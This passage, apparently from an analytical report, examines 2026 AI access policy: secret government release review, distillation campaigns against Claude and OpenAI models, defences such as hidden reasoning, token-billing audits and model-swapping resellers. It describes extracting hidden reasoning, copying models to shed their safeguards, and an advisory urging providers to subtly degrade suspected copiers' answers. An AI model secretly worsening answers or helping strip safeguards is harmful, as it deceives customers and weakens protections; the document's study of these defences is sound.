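That process comes from the White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises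 a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

Officials showed companies the finished framework on 4 August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either condition. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told companies they might add open-weight models. For now, the government reviews closed models, which a company could withdraw after a mistake, but not open-weight models, which nobody could withdraw. A developer who finds the review a burden could avoid it by publishing the model's weights.

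The group Protect Democracy sued in September to see the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) could not establish which models it covered or whether a company could also share a model with foreign governments.

### Is this licensing without a licensing law?

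The administration argues that the framework is voluntary and that the export order was a separate response to one danger. The order relied on a law Congress passed in 2018, the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on new technology essential to national security. Sacks says the government used the law only after Anthropic refused to act. The government lifted the order after 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

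Critics answer that nobody can treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now controls the standards for new models, who gets early access and when the public can use them. Because the rules are secret, officials could favour one company or political party without anyone finding out. The article accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and calls for Congress to create a temporary power with disclosure and judicial review. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank that favours light regulation, also told Fortune (2026) that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

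It is doubtful that the 2018 law covers API access. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's server is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if they already covered it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the rules on foreigners inside the United States apply only when technology is "released" to them, and that Fable users never see the weights or the code.

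According to the essay, Commerce will probably argue that customers can copy a model by distillation, so access amounts to release. But people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with much effort, from the version that runs on a computer, and the rules on releases to foreigners exempt that version. The comparison is good, though copying a model through its answers may be easier than reconstructing source code.

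The critics have the better argument. For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence under a law that probably doesn't cover what it was selling. The disclaimer in the June order doesn't help much, because it limits only what that section authorises and leaves every other law available. OpenAI could perhaps have refused to limit GPT-5.6, but two weeks after the Anthropic letter it had good reason not to try. Anthropic does not object to the government having such a power, but it asked for one with a clear legal process and technical standards, and the June order had neither.

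### Planned retirement

Developers also withdraw models by choice, usually because a newer one has made them uneconomic to run, and they give customers time to prepare. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice for models it has publicly released. OpenAI gave users of the original Davinci about six months, from July 2023 to January 2024.

Even with notice, a company has to choose a replacement, rewrite prompts that relied on how the old model behaved and test everything again. If it hasn't switched by the shutdown date, its software stops getting responses.

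Withdrawing a model can make research that used it permanently impossible to repeat. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, an early programming model. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and that nobody would be able to repeat their experiments. After complaints, OpenAI kept Codex available through its programme for researchers.

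In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could therefore bring an old model back, but a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment still needs the company to agree to run the model. Someone whose results must be repeatable in ten years is safer using a downloaded model, even if it is weaker.

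## Copying models through API accounts

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. It doesn't require the original model's weights, so competitors may be able to reproduce some of what a model can do even if its developer keeps the weights secure. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, it could not take back the answers that people had already collected for distillation. During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US government agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a very large scale.

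### Why sellers can't fully prevent distillation

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers a large set of questions, and a developer trains another model (the student) to give the same answers. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

**loss = −(the sum, over the tokens in the teacher's answer, of log p)**

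Here *p* is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. With natural logarithms, a token the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.11. By training on many answers, the student learns to write more like the teacher and often gets better at the same problems. This usually takes much less computing than having the student find good solutions by trial and error.

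Leading AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Researchers have also used other companies' models. Some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects. The dispute is therefore about permission rather than the technique. Anthropic uses "illicit distillation" to mean covert, industrial-scale copying that the original developer has not authorised.

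A seller can't rule out copying because customers can save the answers they pay for and use them to train another model. It can refuse suspicious requests and hide the model's reasoning, but it still has to give paying customers answers. A single request may also look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which becomes suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of versions of it.

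Copying a model may not always require an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, of buying other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and training partly on them.

Researchers have also recovered limited information about the internals of closed models by querying their APIs.

### The disclosures of 2026

On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, which is probably the best known of the three.

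The campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and other work that agents do. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

OpenAI made a similar complaint that month. It told a House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

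On 10 June, two days before the US government forced it to withdraw Fable, Anthropic accused Alibaba of stealing AI capabilities in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that the letter alleged about 28.8 million exchanges through roughly 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. In the GPT-3 years, an OpenAI employee had thought that only the largest customers could collect enough answers to be a threat. That was reasonable for a single account, but thousands of accounts working together can also collect enough.

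Anthropic's September report named seven companies. It gave figures for five of them, covering different periods:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
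| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| MiniMax and SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Alibaba's total is more than five times the one in the June letter. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the exchanges came after 5 June, by which time Anthropic already knew about the campaign. It may instead have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter. DeepSeek's increase since February is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have become better at finding DeepSeek's accounts.

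The same month, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are also on Anthropic's list, and StepFun. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They are vaguer about quantity, citing "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024.

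On 30 September, OpenAI reported a case of its own. In July it had noticed people extracting reasoning it meant to keep hidden, and by the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators did not break the company's encryption or get into its database. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw they used.

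### How strong is the evidence?

In February, Anthropic explained that it had linked the accounts to particular companies by comparing internet addresses, data attached to the requests and the computer systems behind them. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of one campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people doing the same things on their own services.

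This is good evidence if Anthropic has described it accurately, but outsiders can't check because they don't have the logs. OpenAI published no technical evidence against Moonshot and told CyberScoop it was withholding further details "for security reasons".

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic competes with these companies, and in February it used its findings to argue for limits on selling advanced chips to China. These interests are a reason to want an independent check, though they don't make the findings false.

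The government advisory isn't a very reliable check, because some of its details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have the dates wrong and still be right about the copying. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use.

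None of the accused companies appears to have publicly responded to the figures in detail. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment before publishing its article, which includes no reply.

The general accusation is still very likely true, because OpenAI and Anthropic have separate logs and both accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot. The exact totals are less certain, and so is who inside each accused company approved the campaigns.

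The totals also don't measure how much training data the companies collected. Z.ai, for instance, used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up answers it already had. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over another ten-day period. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi models, but Moonshot showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some for training.

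If that is right, Moonshot exposed its customers' text to a foreign company they had not chosen. Anthropic found internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies in the forwarded requests. It could find them only because it could read what people had sent, so monitoring for copying also reveals a lot about people and companies that had no part in it.

### How much did copying improve the models?

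Nobody has published a measurement of how much the copied answers improved any of the accused companies' models. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run it.

Lambert roughly estimated that the February campaigns yielded 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, though he considers quantity a crude measure of the campaigns' value. If all were output tokens, they would have cost $3.75 million to $10 million at the $25 per million that Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8 in May. That is a small price for a large developer to pay for a lot of expert work, but the developer still needs a good model to start from and the computing power to train it.

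Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and agent work with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It did not publish the size of the gains in its September report. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI trained student models on programming and computer-defence tasks. Students that learned from the teacher's exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries.

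These experiments show that copying can work well, but not that Qwen or Kimi would be much worse without it. Alibaba and Moonshot also have their own researchers, data and training methods. The agencies' description of distillation as the "core" of these companies' strategy goes further than the public evidence. The think tank CNAS (2026) claims more modestly that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower", which seems more plausible to me. A model can learn a great deal from a stronger model's answers, but a company that depended mainly on copying would have to wait for someone else to build a better model to copy.

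### Commercial harm and safety harm

Copying harms the original developer commercially because a competitor gets part of the benefit of its expensive research for the price of the API calls. The competitor can then sell a similar model for less, which adds to the pressure on prices. Customers benefit from that, at least in the short term. The original developer may earn money from the copying, though some of the accounts used stolen cards or other customers' stolen API keys.

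Copying is a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. The filters that check requests run on the seller's servers, so the copier doesn't get them. The copy might learn to refuse dangerous requests if the copier trains it on the original's refusals, but a copier who wants a more obedient model can leave those out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that people can reproduce a model's abilities without its safety measures. If the copier publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw the model as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

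Anthropic also makes the stronger claim, based on its research, that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning is useful for almost everything. If so, a seller can't prevent the safety harm just by blocking dangerous questions. Anthropic gave no figures for this in its September report, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

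But these blocks do seem to help. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt, and that Z.ai's staff moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the preview before it, which it sold only to approved customers. This is some of the best evidence that vetted access protects a dangerous ability from copying. Z.ai's switch also suggests that a copier will go to whichever seller has the weakest protection, so one company's safeguards achieve less if its competitors don't have them.

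How much harm a copy does also depends on what its developer does next. A developer could add good safeguards to a distilled model, or release a model trained from scratch without any. If a company would have reached the same ability six months later anyway, copying only brought the danger forward by six months, though that could still matter a lot if defenders would otherwise have used the time to repair software. Many copied skills, such as sorting data or building an ordinary website, add little danger of their own.

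### The new defences

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new defences had reduced the amount of data copiers harvested. The number of reasoning tokens they extracted fell by around 90% to 99%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic also put the false positive rate below 0.1%.

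To make copying harder, Anthropic hides the model's full reasoning and gives customers a summary, which is less useful for training a copy. It looks for groups of accounts that seem to belong to one organisation and can ask their owners to prove who they are. It also screens requests for signs of copying and blocks those it is confident are attempts to copy the model. Like OpenAI, it shares what it learns with other companies.

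On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported an internal test in which attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, a copier who made a million attempts would still succeed about 2,000 times, unless OpenAI noticed the campaign and closed the accounts first.

Anthropic's figure may also overstate the fall in copying. A company can count only the copying it detects, and some copiers might have found a method it hasn't noticed. Even a real fall of 90% could leave a lot of copying. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by that much, about 15 million would remain, more than MiniMax's whole campaign in the February report. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) argues that some defences look effective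 only because nobody has tested what happens when the copier trains the student model further.

### What honest customers pay

Customers pay for reasoning tokens that they can't read in full. O'Shei objects that they need this text to follow what an agent is doing, because odd reasoning is often the first sign that the agent is going wrong. Hiding the reasoning makes a model harder to copy, but it also means a company may not notice a problem until the agent deletes something. The provider can still monitor the full reasoning, but it knows less about the customer's business.

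The protections also restrict what programmers can do with a conversation. If a program edits an earlier message, OpenAI discards the hidden reasoning that came after it. According to Anthropic's help pages, on several recent Claude models only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it. This account restriction also protects customers, because someone who obtains a leaked conversation can't recover its hidden reasoning.

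A false positive can cost a customer money. When Fable's safeguards mistake a 100,000-token request for an attempt to extract reasoning, the customer pays 80 cents and gets no answer. If this happened to one honest request in a thousand, the average cost would be less than a tenth of a cent per request. But the mistakes probably aren't spread evenly across customers. Someone who studies how models reason is more likely to be mistaken for a copier than someone who summarises invoices, and may be blocked repeatedly.

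Regional bans affect far more people. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks" (The Hacker News, 2026). The ban applies to a hospital in Shanghai as much as to a rival AI developer. It makes copying slower and more expensive, but in the 2026 campaigns companies got around it by using false identities. The ban may even help companies that copy models a little, because honest people in China who want Claude have to use unofficial resellers, and Anthropic says some of these record the conversations and sell them to AI developers.

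The three US agencies make the most troubling proposal. They advise companies that suspect distillation to "subtly alter responses" to make the copied answers less valuable without alerting the copier. An honest customer suspected by mistake would pay full price for an answer that was wrong or worse than usual, with no refusal to reveal the problem. The error could do real damage if the customer were using the model to check a contract or repair software.

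Anthropic's short-lived secret limits on Fable 5 were similar. The company estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). When it dropped them, it explained that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and quicker to build than a visible one, which people can probe for weaknesses. It still apologised and called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" (also quoted in Willison, 2026).

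The same objection applies to altered answers, and large copiers might also notice them. The agencies say the Chinese companies already have sophisticated systems for testing the quality of the answers they collect, partly to detect countermeasures like this one. A large copier might therefore throw the altered answers away, while a small business flagged by mistake would probably trust them.

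## What customers and researchers can check from outside

Customers may never find out that a provider has secretly worsened an answer, and they can't fully check their bills. The provider chooses the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), counts the tokens, and often hides the reasoning it charges for. If it publishes the tokenizer, customers can recount the tokens in the text they sent and the answer they received, but they have to trust the provider's count for the rest.

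Reasoning tokens that the customer cannot see can make up most of the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, so the customer could read only 11% of the output they paid for.

### How the same text can cost twice as much

A model can write the same word with different tokens. Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, imagine a customer who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". A dishonest provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"), and the customer would see the same word.

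The word's price in the table is based on GPT-6.2 Astra's output rate of $40 per million tokens, or $10 per million characters at four characters per token.

| Reported split | Tokens | Charge by token | Charge by character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam + ascus | 2 | $0.00008 | $0.00008 |
| Da + ma + s + cus | 4 | $0.00016 | $0.00008 |

A provider that doubled every token count would probably get caught, because models rarely split common words into such small pieces. Velasco and colleagues therefore tested a subtler fraud. Their hypothetical provider must disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so it reports only splits that the model could plausibly have produced. They used open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families and 600 prompts from a public site where people compare chatbots.

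With one small Llama model, the provider could overcharge by up to 11.2%. The figure fell to 1.8% and then 0.28% as the researchers narrowed the range of tokens the model could choose from. For a customer who spends $100,000 a month on output, those rates amount to between $280 and $11,200 a month. The fraud worked when the model was set to produce unusually varied text, as people do for creative writing, so 11.2% is probably too high for ordinary business use. But real providers disclose much less than this hypothetical one, so a real provider that overcharged wouldn't have to hide it as carefully.

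Competition may make the problem worse. A dishonest seller could advertise half its rival's price per token, report twice as many tokens and earn the same from each customer, while attracting more customers with the lower price.

### Charging by the character

Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character, which customers can count for themselves. They prove that if a bill is the sum of a price for each token, the provider has no reason to misreport the split only when each token's price depends on the characters in it. A provider could convert its prices like this:

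**price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character**

The provider would keep the same average profit but earn more on some answers than on others. In a test with the same Llama model, a provider that had made a 20% profit on every answer still made a profit on 92.4% of them. It lost money mostly on answers in languages other than English, where each token covers fewer characters. Google's per-character prices in 2023 had the same weakness. The proof allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could reduce the problem by charging more for a Chinese character than for a Latin letter.

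Charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making answers longer. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) examines a provider that counts tokens accurately but manipulates the model to produce more of them. Per-character pricing also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because customers can't count characters they can't see. It therefore works best for visible text, which customers can already check to some extent.

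*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes how an independent auditor could check token counts without any change in pricing. The auditor sends prompts to the provider and estimates how many tokens the model would normally use to write each answer. If the reported counts are higher than these estimates on average, evidence of overcharging builds up with each answer. In experiments with open-weight models, the auditor caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one. But the auditor needs to know how likely the model was to choose each possible token. Sellers of closed models don't normally disclose this in full, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

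### Counting reasoning that nobody outside can read

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed an audit for hidden reasoning. It works like this:

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks. It then uses a program chosen by the auditor to turn the text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. The provider combines the embeddings into one short code and gives it to the auditor. It can't change any of them later without changing the code.
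3. The auditor asks for a random sample and checks that it matches the code.
4. The auditor's software scores how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the final answer. Low scores suggest that the provider has added filler.

The researchers tested CoIn by adding fake tokens to reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 model about medicine, programming, mathematics and general questions. The audit detected up to 94.7% of cases with three fake tokens for every real one, and 40.1% with 10% fake tokens.

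If each audit had an independent 40.1% chance of catching the fraud, three audits would catch it 79% of the time, but they would also accuse more honest providers. The part of CoIn that compares reasoning with the answer misclassified about 12% of genuine samples, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends. A falsely accused provider has to reveal the reasoning it wanted to hide to prove it was honest.

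A more serious weakness of CoIn is that it needs the provider to cooperate. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider can defeat token audits, including CoIn, when the provider itself supplies the evidence.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses a simpler problem. A bill may include the same call twice or attribute a charge to the wrong job, which can easily happen when an AI agent makes hundreds of calls through a middleman. In the proposed system, the provider signs a receipt for each call and an auditor matches the receipts to the bill. This adds 54 to 66 milliseconds per request, so the delay is not much of an obstacle. The receipts can show which calls a customer is paying for, but they don't prove that the provider counted the hidden tokens correctly.

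### Paying for one model and getting another

A provider could also report the right number of tokens but generate them with a cheaper model. One way to save money is quantization, which means storing the model's weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether customers could notice, again using open-weight models:

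| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Train software to tell the two versions' writing apart | About 50% correct, no better than guessing |
| Compare scores on a general knowledge test | 78.2% for the original Llama 3 70B and 77.8% for the quantized version |
| Compare large samples of answers statistically | No better than chance when the provider swapped one request in five |
| Ask the model what it is | Easy to defeat by telling the model to give a false name |
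| Compare the probabilities it gave to each token | The best of these methods, but it requires a copy of the real model |

Most customers of a closed model can't do the last check, because they have no copy of the model for comparison. They can rerun their own tests regularly and watch for a drop in quality, but a small drop could also be due to chance or an announced update.

The researchers' most promising solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which software and weights it is running. They tested this with a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at once, the chip generated about 3% fewer tokens per second, and the first token of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. Customers would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. That seems better to me, since the manufacturer has less to gain from inflating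 a particular customer's bill. However, the method works only if the provider agrees to use it.

### Is anyone actually being cheated?

These experiments prove that a provider could cheat, but none showed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google doing so. The evidence of real discrepancies involves resellers.

For *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) bought access through ten commercial gateways, which are marketplaces like OpenRouter. For GPT-4o, two of the gateways charged 7.6% and 62.8% more than their published prices and reported token counts implied. The other eight charged the right amount, as did OpenAI. This test would not have revealed false token counts, because it used the counts each seller reported.

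Some gateways may also have been swapping models. The researchers trained software to recognise GPT-5's answers. It recognised 97% of the answers from OpenAI but only 13% of the supposed GPT-5 answers from one gateway.

Unofficial resellers, which offer access to closed models in places where the developers don't sell them, such as China, look worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these services, used in 187 research papers. The team tested 24 model listings from three of the services by sending chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models, and 11 listings failed. The "GPT-5" sold by two services looked more like GLM-4, a small open-weight model from China. The method was right 96% of the time in a trial where the researchers knew which model was answering, so a few of the 11 results could be mistakes, but probably not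 most.

The differences were large enough to be dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the three resellers. When tested with one method of getting past safeguards, Google's version scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resellers' about 0.67, so a researcher who used a reseller would have concluded that Gemini was safer than it was.

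Many models let customers pay for more reasoning, and a reseller can secretly change this setting too. A reseller that charges a flat fee saves money by reducing the reasoning, while one that charges by the token earns more by increasing it. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests for this by sending the same puzzle twice, once at the paid setting and once at a lower one. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. The paid setting would then win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time, so such a run is good evidence that the setting makes a difference.

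Researchers tested seven resellers, and six failed on at least one model. The test costs less than 20 cents for most models and doesn't rely on anything the seller reports, but it worked on only 20 of the 27 models the researchers tried. A pass shows only that the reseller provided more reasoning at the higher setting than at the lower one, so the customer might still get less reasoning than they paid for.

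There is some evidence that the developers themselves make billing mistakes. Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026) reported an estimate of overcharges that June. The sum is tiny next to either company's revenue, and an error isn't evidence of deliberate cheating.

A large developer has a lot to lose from faking token counts, and it can legally earn more by raising its prices or releasing a model that reasons for longer. Velasco and colleagues answer that a good reputation hasn't always kept companies honest, citing carmakers that falsified emissions data. They worry more about small providers, which have less reputation to lose. I think the leading developers are unlikely to overcharge deliberately. But the lack of evidence that they do is only mildly reassuring, because nobody outside these companies can do the test that would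 settle the question.

### What safety researchers need

A researcher who studies a closed model has a similar problem. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, tried to establish how much access safety research requires. They divided access into five kinds:

- **Sampling:** sending prompts and reading the answers, sometimes with the probability of each token
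- **Fine-tuning:** training the model further
- **Inspecting:** looking at the weights and at the calculations the model makes while it works
- **Modifying:** changing those weights or calculations
- **Background information:** details of the training data, design and related models

They then reviewed published safety papers to see how often each kind of access was used, and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed and what they couldn't get.

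Some researchers dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to a suitable model. This was a particular problem for anyone studying behaviour that appears only in the most capable models. Others could describe what a model did but not explain it, because they knew too little about its design and training.

Researchers could run many tests of what a model could do by sampling its outputs, although they preferred to fine-tune the model first. Sampling was not enough for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers, because that often requires inspecting and changing the model's internal calculations. The researchers disagreed about how soon interpretability would produce reliable safety tests. If it does, an ordinary API will not be enough to run them.

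Bucknall and Trager proposed that providers offer a "research API" to people they trust, with strong security and five features that go beyond an ordinary API. The table compares the proposal with what has happened since:

| Proposed feature | What it is good for | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the model | Explaining why it behaves as it does | OpenAI's API signals that a configuration has changed but doesn't explain the change |
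| Token probabilities and a choice of sampling methods | Seeing how close the model came to a different answer | In March 2025, OpenAI showed up to 20 probabilities per token and Anthropic showed none |
| Stable versions | Repeating an experiment | Developers still retire models, usually with notice |
| Fine-tuning | Testing what a model can do after more training | OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users |
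| Families of related models | Isolating the effect of size or training | Developers sell several sizes but don't usually disclose everything else that differs |

The loss of fine-tuning matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it. Further training can remove the refusal, and someone who stole the weights might do this. An evaluator who can only send prompts may therefore underestimate the danger. But a customer with bad intentions could use fine-tuning in the same way, so there is a good safety reason not to offer it to everyone. That reason doesn't apply to a few evaluators whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

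Researchers can also no longer see much of the models' reasoning, which providers hide partly to prevent copying. Someone who wants to know whether a model planned to deceive a user would learn much more from the full reasoning than from a summary. Free credits for academics help a small university afford a large experiment, but they don't reveal anything more than paid access does.

Amazon's Nova Forge offers checkpoints that customers can train further, which comes closer to what researchers asked for. But Amazon designed it for businesses, and researchers who study the most capable models would need the same access to those.

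### Access for outside evaluators

Some outsiders get more access than the public does. Government testers in Britain and the United States have tried out Fable 5's safeguards, and the White House order of June 2026 invites developers to give officials early access to new models. Early access gives testers more time, but it doesn't necessarily let them see inside the model.

Auditors usually describe access by how much of the model they can see. With black-box access, they send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets them see all its weights and calculations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adapts this into three levels, each giving evaluators more information about the model. It suggests that the highest level might suit a model that is much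 more capable than earlier ones, or one whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

Developers mostly offer outside testers the lowest level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, source code, training data and the company's own test results as "highly limited", and says that even API access for auditors is at the developer's discretion. Some companies don't usually disclose which outside testers they work with, so the public can't judge how independent or well qualified those testers are.

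Providers have reasons to be careful about giving outsiders more access. Someone who can see more of a model can copy more of it, and anyone who can download the weights might leak them. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers removed or restricted an API feature after researchers used it to work out the full set of probabilities behind a model's answers. Access to real conversations could also expose customers' private information.

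Auditors reply that providers can offer levels of access between publishing everything and revealing almost nothing. Bucknall and Trager's principle is to give each researcher the least access that the work requires. For example, an evaluator could send an experiment to the provider, which would run it on its own servers and return only the results. This protects the model's weights well, but the evaluator must trust the provider to run the experiment honestly, unless trusted hardware can certify that it did.

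CoIn measured how much a limited audit can leak. It gave a language model the embeddings and tokens that an auditor would see for 100 mathematics problems and asked the model to reconstruct the hidden reasoning. The reconstructions kept much of the meaning but little of the wording. OpenAI has found that exact reasoning is better than summaries for training a copy, so this leak may be tolerable, especially with one auditor under contract. The leak would be riskier if thousands of anonymous customers could request audits.

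Concern about copying justifies limiting what the public can see much better than it justifies limiting what evaluators can see, because a handful of vetted people running a few thousand tests are not much like the campaigns that collected millions of answers through fake accounts. Providers may also have a less respectable reason to limit evaluators' access, since a thorough evaluation can delay a profitable launch.

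As long as access is voluntary, an evaluator who publishes embarrassing results risks not being invited back. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this by asking the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but what counts as appropriate is open to argument. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill introduced on 23 July 2026 whose full name includes "Independent Evaluation". It also cites an October Reuters report on a fight over how much of these independent reviews the public will see. A private review may help the developer fix its model, but customers and other researchers still have to take the company's word for the result.
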